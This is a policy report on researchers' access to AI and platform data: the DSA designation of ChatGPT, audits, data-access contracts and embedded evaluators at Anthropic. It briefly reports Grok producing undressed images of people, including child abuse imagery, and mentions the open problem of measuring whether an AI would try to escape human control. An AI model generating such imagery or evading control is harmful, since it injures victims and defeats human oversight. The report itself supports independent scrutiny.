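Until 2026, researchers could not use Article 40 to request data from a standalone chatbot, because the European Commission had not designated one. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. It will also have to give data to vetted researchers. The Irish regulator will decide on their applications, since OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland. A team that applies in the first week of January could wait until about the end of April for a decision, or longer if the regulator extends the deadline.

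A court challenge would probably not give OpenAI much extra time. Amazon persuaded a court to suspend its duty to publish data on its advertisers, but a higher court restored the duty (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Amazon and Zalando both lost their main cases against designation and have appealed.

### Whether the designation covers chat

The designation is based on the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts that number at 159.1 million. OpenAI has since reported, in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a monthly average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026. Both numbers are far above the threshold of 45 million. But most safety claims about ChatGPT concern chat rather than search. OpenAI's crisis figures, for example, describe conversations in general,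 whether or not ChatGPT used search.

A count of search users also doesn't show how much of their use is search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If that is right, a designation limited to search would leave out more than half of queries.

The Commission has not clearly settled whether the duties apply to the whole of ChatGPT. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes its statement that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini notes that ChatGPT Search passed the threshold but the Commission designated "ChatGPT", and he considers the question open. The Commission's announcement mentions users' mental well-being,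 but only in a list of risks that also applies to Reddit and Roblox, so the list is weak evidence either way.

The main argument for including chat comes from Article 34. It requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", as well as from the way people use the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could count as a related system. In practice, chat and search are hard to separate, because a language model writes the answer whether or not it draws on web pages. If the model tends to agree with a user's delusions, it may do so in both cases.

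Lorente and Gardhouse, of the nonprofit The Future Society, go further and argue that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even when it answers from what it learned in training, because it meets the same need for information. This is harder to accept because the DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites, and a model answering from its training doesn't search any. Their reasoning might also make an offline encyclopedia a search engine.

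The argument against including chat starts from the same definition. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the expert Barata objects that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Snapchat's designation is a precedent for covering only part of a product, since it includes the social network but not messaging. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the DSA should now cover, for example, a request to name the candidates in a local election, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

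Bassini raises the more basic objection that the DSA regulates intermediaries, which pass on what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes most of its answers itself. This objection could threaten the whole designation if a court took it seriously. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) noted in February that no court had yet applied the definition of a search engine to generative AI.

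The Snapchat precedent is less convincing for ChatGPT because Snapchat's users can tell a private message from a public post, while ChatGPT may start searching halfway through a conversation. If someone describes suicidal thoughts in ten messages and then asks ChatGPT to look up a nearby clinic, a narrow reading would require the regulator to separate the last answer from the ten messages that explain it. The case for including chat is therefore strong when a conversation contains a search, but much weaker when a user spends months in role-play with the chatbot and never triggers one.

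### What researchers could request from OpenAI

The two readings would lead to very different requests.

| Claim to check | If only search is covered | If chat is a related system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who show signs of suicidal planning | Labels for conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web | The EU part of the full sample, with labels and the classifier's error counts |
| Fall in bad responses after a model update | Graded answers that used web results | All graded live responses from before and after the update |
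| Parental alerts work | Probably nothing | Numbers of alerts sent and missed, and the delays |
| Answers about elections are reliable | Queries, cited sources and the company's checks of searched answers | The same, plus conversations in which users asked for voting advice |

If the narrow reading prevails, a researcher could still learn something about OpenAI's crisis figures but couldn't recalculate them. Conversations that include a search may differ from the rest, for instance because people looking for help ask for phone numbers and clinics, so a rate from these conversations alone would not show whether the 0.15% figure was right.

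Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that even without the related-system argument, the risk assessment has to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. That could give outsiders access to a good deal of information about the model's design. Applicants who also want chat data could list it as a separate item and explain how it relates to search, so that the regulator can approve one part if it rejects the other.

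The right to public data under Article 40(12) will be less useful here because it doesn't cover private conversations. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT, which could help check claims about advertising but not about users' mental health.

### AI products that remain outside

ChatGPT is the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons, and Peers listed no later designations as of October 18, 2026. Those rules therefore still didn't cover standalone chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude or companion apps such as Replika. The designation covers ChatGPT as a service, so it doesn't apply to a therapy app that another company builds on OpenAI's models.

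The Commission can designate only search engines and online platforms, and an online platform must store what users provide and spread it to the public. A companion app that never searches the web and keeps every conversation private may fit neither category, in which case the Commission could not designate it even if it had 100 million users. The claims companies make about such apps are among those that most need checking, because people use the apps for emotional support.

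An AI product can also come under the rules as part of a larger service. X's designation covers the chatbot Grok where X has built it into the social network, so a researcher could request data on Grok's safeguards there. A separate Grok app would raise the same legal problem as any other standalone chatbot. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before releasing them on the social network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). Users had been able to have Grok undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse resulted.

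### Yearly risk reports and paid audits

A designated company must write a yearly risk assessment and pay an independent auditor to examine its compliance. It publishes the assessment and the auditor's report only after the audit. The first group of companies had to assess their risks by August 2023, and the public saw the results in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would be due in January 2027 and public around April 2028.

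Asking the Commission for a report earlier may not help. The European Ombudsman (2026) criticised the Commission for refusing even to consider releasing a report by X. The Commission had argued that it could presume such reports confidential, and the Ombudswoman disagreed. She closed the case 17 months after the complaint.

The reports show outsiders which risks a company recognises. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that Google had added people's use of AI to think about suicide and their unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its listed risks. A researcher can quote such a passage in an Article 40 application, since a company can hardly deny that a risk is systemic after listing it as one.

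But, as Scott and Jahangir warn, the reports don't show whether users are safe. In its 2026 report, TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Readers can't tell whether these were all the AI-generated videos on TikTok, or what share it missed. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But it mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating images made with X's own chatbot.

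EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concludes that the risk assessment reports are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* recommends that platforms publish measurable indicators so that outsiders can check whether protective measures work.

Auditors could fill some of these gaps. Article 37 gives them access to all relevant data and premises, so they could draw a new sample of posts, label it and compare the result with the company's figure, but most have done much less. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round audits in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that the auditors mainly checked procedure, such as whether a company had documented its process and linked each risk to a measure.

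For example, at least three auditors recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature is critical enough to need its own risk assessment, without judging whether a particular launch had needed one. This will matter for OpenAI because AI products, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* observes, change quickly through model updates and new features. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI has a rule for deciding which updates are critical without checking whether the rule lets risky updates through.

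#### X's change of auditor

In 2024, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, became the only auditor to issue negative opinions on how a company managed systemic risk. It found gaps in X's assessment of its recommendation system, moderation and advertising. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it. Outside researchers would have found this very hard to discover.

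X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach different conclusions. For its 2025 audit, X hired another firm, BDO, which issued no opinion on the matters under investigation. BDO was following guidance from an industry group of auditors. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen.

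Changing auditors isn't improper in itself, and some other EU rules require companies to do it so that auditors stay independent. But of the 19 companies and services in Albert's comparison, only X and AliExpress changed. X's motive is hard to prove, but after a year of criticism, it received no judgment on the same questions. A company that can choose its auditor can choose one whose policy is to stay silent during an investigation, when an outside opinion would be most useful.

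This also makes the overall results look better. KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits, reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. In both rounds, all the rest were "positive with comments", so the percentages apparently exclude opinions that auditors withheld. If an auditor withholds an opinion instead of giving a negative one, the negative share falls even though the company has changed nothing.

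Audits can still put useful criticism on the record. Pornhub refused again in 2026 to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that doing so would push people to less safe alternatives. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. That judgment concerned a missing safeguard, and it is easier to show that a safeguard is missing than to determine whether an existing one works.

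### Who may see the data under other laws

Other laws require AI companies to disclose information, but most have the companies give it to a regulator. An academic who wants to check a claim needs to know who may see the underlying records.

| Law or bill | Who gets information from the company | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Regulators, auditors and vetted researchers | Data on systemic risks and protective measures | Applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 |
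| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, access to models, serious incidents | Commission's enforcement powers in use since August 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Researchers, once the government makes rules | Information for research on online safety | Details undecided in September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A state emergency office | Serious incidents and summaries of catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
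| California's SB 243 | A state suicide-prevention office, which publishes data | Yearly number of crisis referrals | First reports due July 2027 |
| US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Approved researchers | Platform data | Bill in the Senate |

#### The EU AI Act

ChatGPT is subject to both the EU's AI Act, which has rules for general-purpose models, and the DSA, which covers ChatGPT as a service (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*). Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code.

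These powers are stronger than those of any vetted researcher in one respect, because the Commission can examine the model itself. But academics can't apply to use them. The Commission has to appoint them, and confidentiality rules limit what they could publish afterwards. An evaluation of a model wouldn't necessarily include records of how people use it, but the Commission could request those records where it needs them to assess compliance, for example with the duty to track and report serious incidents.

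The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that signed its safety chapter promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models as part of monitoring after release. The evaluators can test how a model responds, but the code doesn't require developers to share users' conversations with them.

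The code also focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A claim about users in a mental health crisis fits the DSA's list of risks better.

#### The UK's unfinished scheme

The UK may eventually offer researchers something closer to Article 40. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government require online services to provide information for independent research on online safety. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) explains that the government had still not decided on governance, funding and technical design in September 2026. A UK taskforce report, with Boutopoulou as lead author, proposes an independent body between researchers and platforms. This body would make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill, but it would take time to set up.

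The scheme will help with chatbots only if they fall under the UK's Online Safety Act, which covers search services and services where users share content with each other. In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, said that a chatbot that searches several websites could count as a search service. The UK could therefore face the same question about search and chat as the EU.

#### California's two laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful models. They must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts the incident reports from public records requests, and the office publishes only anonymised summaries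 of them. An early version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users in separate conversations might therefore never produce a reportable incident.

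SB 243 is much closer to the claims OpenAI made in October 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish data from the reports, so outsiders will get a number based on actual use without having to apply for it.

Outsiders can't calculate a rate from this number alone. An operator's report of 100,000 referrals could mean 100,000 people in distress or 20,000 people who each saw the message five times. The law as signed in 2025 doesn't require operators to report how many users they have or how many cases their systems missed. Users harmed by a violation can sue, and individual lawsuits may reveal more detailed records.

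#### US federal proposals

Federal regulators already have some power to see deployment data. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor harm from companion chatbots. The FTC can compel companies to answer questions for a study like this one, but researchers see only what it decides to publish.

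Boutopoulou notes that senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under the 2023 version, researchers would have applied to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have had to give data to approved projects. That version defined a platform as a service where users mainly interact with content from other users, which would exclude a private chatbot. Another bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, covers advanced AI directly. It would make developers submit their models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy but would not give academics a right to request records of how people use those models.

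## Negotiating a data-access agreement with a company

Researchers who have no legal right to a company's records need the company's consent. They usually get it through a data-access agreement, a contract that sets what data they may see, what they may do with it and what they may publish. Because the company can refuse, researchers have little to bargain with except their credibility.

A company can benefit from that credibility. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor, spent three years observing a joint study by Meta and outside academics. In an interview titled *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he said he thought Meta's researchers worked with outsiders mainly so that others would take their research seriously. A company with that motive has some reason to accept terms it can't fully control.

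### Social Science One

In 2018, academics and Facebook launched Social Science One, a commission meant to give independent researchers data on social media and elections. *New model for industry–academic partnerships*, the paper that set out the idea, argued that data sharing would work only if it protected users' privacy, company secrets and scientific independence.

The written terms favoured the researchers. According to Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ*, nonprofit foundations funded the research, and Facebook could reject a proposal or publication only for breaking the law or endangering users' privacy. If Facebook withheld relevant data, the commission had a right and a duty to report this publicly.

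Facebook delivered the data late and incomplete. Nelson (2019) reported in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that 83 funded scholars had received only part of what they had been told to expect, and that some could not complete their projects. The funders recommended winding the project down if Facebook didn't deliver the rest by September 30, 2019. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that nearly 20 employees were working on the project and that it was technically harder than the company had expected.

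That December, the commission used its right to complain. Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) said Facebook had still not provided anything approaching adequate access. PYMNTS's *Unprecedented Facebook Data-Sharing Plan Takes Off After Privacy Delays* (2020) reported that research began in earnest only in February 2020. Even then, Facebook's privacy protections made some of the data useless for research.

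The contract helps explain why the scholars could do so little about the delay. The main terms of Facebook's *Research Data Agreement* refer to data that Facebook "may make available" and supplies "as is", and they let either side leave with 30 days' notice. They set out the researchers' duties in detail but don't oblige Facebook to deliver anything by a particular date. The right to complain let the public learn about the problem, but it didn't require Facebook to deliver the data.

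### The 2020 US election studies

Meta then tried a closer collaboration. Academics connected with Social Science One worked with the company's researchers on 17 planned papers about Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election. They surveyed consenting users several times and linked the answers to platform records.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In three of them, the researchers changed what randomly chosen users saw. One experiment showed the newest posts first instead of ranking them by algorithm, another removed reshared posts, and a third reduced posts from like-minded sources. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Wagner's summary that changing feeds or removing reshared posts did not reduce polarization. Removing reshared posts also left people knowing less about politics.

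The academics had strong safeguards. They took no money from Meta, registered their studies in advance and had the final say on methods and interpretation. An outside academic was lead author of every paper. Meta could block work that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. Its executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings and carried out 41 interviews.

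He found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but in *Science* he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it shouldn't be a model for others. Meta paid for the study. The academics couldn't analyse individual users' raw data on their own computers, though they could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it. Meta also wouldn't let them invent new features to test.

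Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what else they knew. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another team in the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of candour. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta provided virtually all the data the academics requested. The two accounts are compatible, because the academics could request only data they knew existed.

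Meta's researchers also influenced which papers were published first. They recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. This made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed. But the first headlines were mostly favourable to Meta, with 13 papers still to come.

#### Temporary changes to the feed

The main scientific dispute concerns Andrew Guess and colleagues' experiment with newest-first feeds, which ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the newest-first feed, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm was limiting misinformation.

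Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm was not in its usual state, because Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original article did not report these changes. Using a separate Facebook dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on November 3.

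The algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 0.591 times that of the newest-first feed, or 41% lower. If the temporary changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ratio without them would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78, and the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. If they affected only the 51 days from November 3, out of 91, the gap would be about 32%. In both cases, the algorithmic feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, but by a much smaller margin. These are rough estimates, because the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently and Bagchi and colleagues can't prove that the changes caused the whole drop.

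The original article did warn that its results might differ under another ranking system, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge. Random assignment also makes the comparison of the two feeds fair for the weeks studied. But readers were likely to apply the result to Facebook's ordinary algorithm, where it may not hold. *Science*'s editors wrote an editorial about the criticism, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The journal also issued a correction that December, listed as Guess (2024), *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*.

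Meta had an obvious reason, other than influencing the study, for temporarily changing its product while the study ran, and newspapers had reported some of the changes. But registering a study in advance binds only the researchers. The company can still change the product partway through, so the agreement should require it to log changes.

The critics also worked under a data-sharing agreement. They used the dataset of shared links that Facebook had created for Social Science One, and Meta did not review their paper. Although Social Science One had been slow and disappointing, its data let outsiders check the more prestigious project that followed it.

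### What to settle before the analysis

The contract should include the safety claim word for word, with its population, period, unit and comparison. Otherwise, the parties may find out only at the end that they were studying different things.

| Clause | Wording that protects independence | What the company will want | Workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The researchers choose the question, outcomes and comparison. | A list of approved topics | The company may object only on stated legal or privacy grounds |
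| Data | The company will list all relevant records and deliver those requested by a fixed date. | To offer existing datasets "as is" | It declares the list complete to its knowledge and logs product changes |
| Code | The researchers run their own code on individual records. | To have its staff run the code | A third party hosts the data |
| Registration | The researchers register the analysis before seeing any outcomes. | To keep the plan private | A third party holds the dated plan until publication |
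| Funding | The researchers take no money from the company. | To offer grants or temporary jobs | The company pays an independent body in advance |

An approved list of topics can steer research even if nobody interferes afterwards. Meta's current pilot for Instagram data invites four kinds of study, none of which is about whether a particular Instagram safety tool works. One of the pilot's examples is whether people's existing beliefs about social media affect the measured link with their well-being. That question is legitimate, but it is close to Meta's objection to Project Mercury, its own unpublished study of people who stopped using Facebook.

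Researchers need the list of data before they finish designing the study, and it should include earlier internal studies of the same question. Mozilla Foundation's *Fairer Terms for Researcher Access to Data*, a model contract drafted by the data rights agency AWO, requires the platform to state that the data are complete and accurate to its knowledge, and that they include all the requested data it controls. It also allows only three grounds for refusal: the platform doesn't have the data or can't technically supply them, the request falls outside the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), or another law forbids it. The contract covers public data under the DSA, so a company will resist similar terms for private records.

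In its standard terms for research tools, Meta (2025) gives no warranty that the data are accurate or complete. Since no large dataset is perfect, a fair compromise between this and a full warranty is a promise that the data are accurate and complete as far as the company knows. Such a promise would have given researchers some recourse when Facebook supplied a faulty dataset.

If company staff run the analysis, the researchers can first send a small invented dataset for which they know the right answer. This catches mistakes in running the code, but it doesn't reveal whether someone removed records from the real data beforehand. Having a third party host the data is better because researchers can then look for odd gaps themselves.

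The registered plan should name every outcome and commit the researchers to reporting all of them. If there will be several papers, the plan should also set their order of publication, so that nobody can choose it after seeing the results.

Refusing company money protects researchers' independence but excludes those who can't afford to work without it. Wagner pointed out that many scholars outside the United States could not have joined the election studies on those terms. Foundations are an alternative, but Social Science One's funders began to withdraw when the data did not arrive. An independent fund would avoid both problems if the company paid into it beforehand and had no right to take the money back.

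### What to settle before publication

| Clause | Wording that protects independence | What the company will want | Workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review period | The company has seven days to comment. | Several weeks, repeated for each revision | 30 days once, then seven days for new material only |
| Redaction | The company may remove only personal data and trade secrets listed in advance. | To remove anything confidential | A named third party settles disputes, and the paper marks each cut |
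| Publication | After the review, the researchers may publish without consent. | Approval, or a way to end the project | The right to publish survives termination |
| Refusals | The researchers may report what they requested and why the company refused. | Confidential negotiations | They describe the kind of data without technical details |
| Later access | Other researchers may test the result with different methods. | No access, or exact repetition only | A limited number of teams use the same secure system |
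| Liability | Each side pays for harm it causes, up to a limit. | Researchers to cover its losses | The university signs and insures the project |
| Deletion | The data stay available until a fixed date. | Deletion on request | A third party keeps a sealed copy |

**Review and redaction.** Facebook's 2019 agreement gave the company 30 days to check for personal data and confidential information, after which the researchers could publish. Social Science One's *Research Data Agreement*, a commentary by the project's co-chairs, counts the lack of a company veto among the contract's most important features.

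Meta's review of drafts could be slow. In its *Policy guide* (2022), Meta told researchers to submit drafts 30 days before sending them to a journal, and again after any material change. A paper that changed materially twice during peer review could therefore spend 90 days with Meta. Under Mozilla's model contract, researchers need only make reasonable efforts to give seven days' notice. Meta now asks only for notice upon publication when researchers rely solely on data from its standard tools, which mostly contain public posts. It can evidently accept a lighter process when the data are less sensitive.

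Even a right to redact only confidential information can be broad if the contract defines "confidential" broadly. Under Facebook's agreement, the term could include any non-public information about the company's practices that it marked as confidential. The contract should therefore list what the company may never redact, such as totals, error rates, definitions and the study's conclusions. The published report should also show where each redaction was made and why, which matters to readers of partly redacted reports such as METR's assessment of Anthropic.

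**Refusals.** Social Science One was able to complain publicly because its founders had secured the right to do so. Meta's current terms bar researchers from making public announcements or commenting on the company "regarding these Terms", except as the rules on publication allow. A cautious university lawyer might read that as barring researchers from discussing a refused request. A sentence that expressly permits researchers to report refusals does the company little harm if its reasons for refusing are good.

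**Later access.** Meta did not let researchers share the link data with journals or other scholars who had not signed the agreement. But the researchers could publish the identifiers of the links they had studied, so that another approved researcher could rebuild the dataset. This is a sensible arrangement for sensitive data, as long as the company keeps approving researchers, including those who doubt the first result.

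**Liability.** In 2019 Facebook agreed to defend researchers against claims caused by its own negligence or privacy violations. Meta's 2025 terms, written for a different programme, require researchers to cover the company's losses from any actual or alleged breach on their side. The terms cap damages at $1 million or the amount Meta paid the institution in the past year, whichever is greater, but the cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality or data protection, which researchers are most likely to be accused of. Few academics should accept the 2025 terms without their university's protection.

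Meta can end access for any reason or none, and can require researchers to delete the data. A team that publishes an unwelcome result could therefore lose the data it needs to answer criticism. Permanent storage is unrealistic because the law limits how long companies can keep personal data, but a sealed copy kept for three years after publication would cover most disputes.

Researchers rarely get everything they ask for, so it makes sense to concede matters of convenience first, for example by accepting a secure system or a full 30-day review. The right to publish without the company's consent and the right to report refusals are worth ending negotiations over, because without them the public may see only the studies the company likes.

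### The Instagram pilot

Meta's pilot with the Center for Open Science (COS), a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, includes several of these protections. Center for Open Science (2024) announced it in January 2024 as a two-year project on social media and well-being. Researchers recruit their own participants, who can agree to share their Instagram records.

The Center for Open Science (COS) pilot on social media and youth well-being uses Registered Reports, a format in which reviewers judge the question and method before the researchers collect data. If the reviewers accept the plan, they commit to publishing the result whatever it is. COS and an unpaid board of academics choose the projects, using a lottery if too many are good enough. According to the COS *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being*, Meta does not see the researchers' names or hypotheses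 when it decides which data to provide. For accepted studies, Meta's answers become public unless the editors approve an exception, so researchers don't have to confront the company to make a refusal visible.

The pilot is not fully independent of Meta, which gave COS a grant to run it and decides what data to release. Meta's reasons for refusing extra data include trade secrets and possible effects on its operations, and its *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) says this list is not exhaustive. The conflict-of-interest rules also cover ideological or nonprofit memberships that may bias a researcher. COS, not Meta, applies these rules, but a strict reading could exclude informed critics along with partisans.

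The available data include times of use, likes and some safety settings, but not the content of posts and messages, or anything Meta has inferred about users. Each authorisation covers at most 30 days. Before delivering the data, Meta also removes accounts that participants have deleted or deactivated. This could matter a great deal in a study of well-being, because people who leave Instagram may be those who felt worst while using it. Researchers can compare the survey answers of participants who disappear from the data with those of participants who remain.

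After publication, up to three other teams per study can repeat the analysis. They must apply through COS and finish within three years. Meta says the limit of three allows for a tie-break if the first two teams disagree. But these teams must use the same data and methods, so the rule doesn't cover reanalyses that exclude different users or choose another outcome.

The pilot has taken longer than planned. Researchers were due to submit final reports by October 2025, and editors were due to finish their reviews by December. In June 2026, Meta was still updating the user guide and describing how it would deliver data. CASD, the French secure data centre that hosts the records, says the pilot can include at most seven projects. Even if all seven succeed, they will cover only consenting volunteers, so they can't verify a figure that Meta publishes about all Instagram users.

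### Academic studies of ChatGPT records

AI companies have also worked with academics, but the academics have had less access to ordinary users' records than readers might assume from the joint author lists.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., March 2025) describes two parallel studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations, without people reading them, and surveyed over 4,000 users. MIT ran a 28-day randomised trial with nearly 1,000 consenting participants, who used text or one of two voice modes and received different kinds of conversation tasks.

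The trial is easier to check than the analysis of three million conversations. Another university could recruit new participants and repeat the trial, although OpenAI may since have changed the model. Participants who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they chose how much to use it, so random assignment doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Outsiders can try the published classifiers on other chat logs, but they can't check whether OpenAI's sample or labels were right.

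The second case is *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in September 2025. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and the Harvard economist David Deming was a co-author. Cunningham left OpenAI the same month, reportedly with the complaints about its economic research described earlier.

The team used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations, and no team member read the messages. To study users' jobs, it matched accounts with employment data in a secure environment that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. It tested its classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by comparing their labels with labels assigned by people.

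Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This matters for safety because it suggests that emotional support is a small part of ChatGPT's use. But the figure doesn't show how many users have such conversations. The sample also left out minors, deleted conversations and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Users may be especially likely to delete an intimate conversation or opt out before starting one.

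| | Who could analyse the records | What an outsider can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta election studies | Meta's researchers, using code the academics could check | The published analysis, where Meta or its archive grants access |
| Instagram pilot | Approved academics, in a secure system | The same analysis, by up to three teams |
| OpenAI and MIT, platform study | OpenAI's automated tools | The classifiers, on other conversations |
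| OpenAI and MIT, trial | The research team, with participants' consent | The trial, with new participants |
| NBER paper | The team's automated tools, without reading messages | The classifiers, on WildChat |

The NBER circulates working papers before peer review, so publication there doesn't mean that outsiders have verified the numbers. A useful next step would be to let a second team draw a new sample inside OpenAI's secure system and change the exclusions. That team wouldn't need to read anyone's messages either, unless it wanted to test the labels.

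Anthropic has taken a more open approach but shares less detail. Since February 2025 it has published data with its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anyone can download the files without asking permission or submitting a draft, so the usual disputes over review and publication don't arise. But the files contain totals that Anthropic's automated system produced for categories the company chose. An academic can recalculate the percentages and draw different conclusions, but can't relabel a conversation or count a type of harm that Anthropic didn't include. Checking a claim about suicidal users, for example, would still require an agreement covering the underlying records.

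## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its staff, tools and internal records. They can ask staff which experiments ran last month, or why the company never made a result public. Academics who sign a data-access agreement get the records it lists, and they can't easily ask for a record they have never heard of.

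An embedded evaluator's work is hard for others to repeat because it relies on documents and conversations that most readers will never see, so readers have to trust one team's judgement. Academic researchers, by contrast, usually provide a method and sometimes a dataset that another approved team can analyse.

Evaluators also differ from financial auditors, who compare a company's accounts with established standards and whose ties to the companies they audit are restricted by law. Evaluators mostly work at the AI company's invitation and have no comparable standards to apply. Cotra (2026) therefore worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape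 human control. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity.

The objection is weaker for claims about deployment. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could get the missing counts behind the 0.15% suicide figure and recalculate it with existing methods.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In a September 2026 essay that also called for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started.

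Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Under the arrangement, evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions with as much of the evidence as they can share.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account, gives the fullest list of terms. The METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

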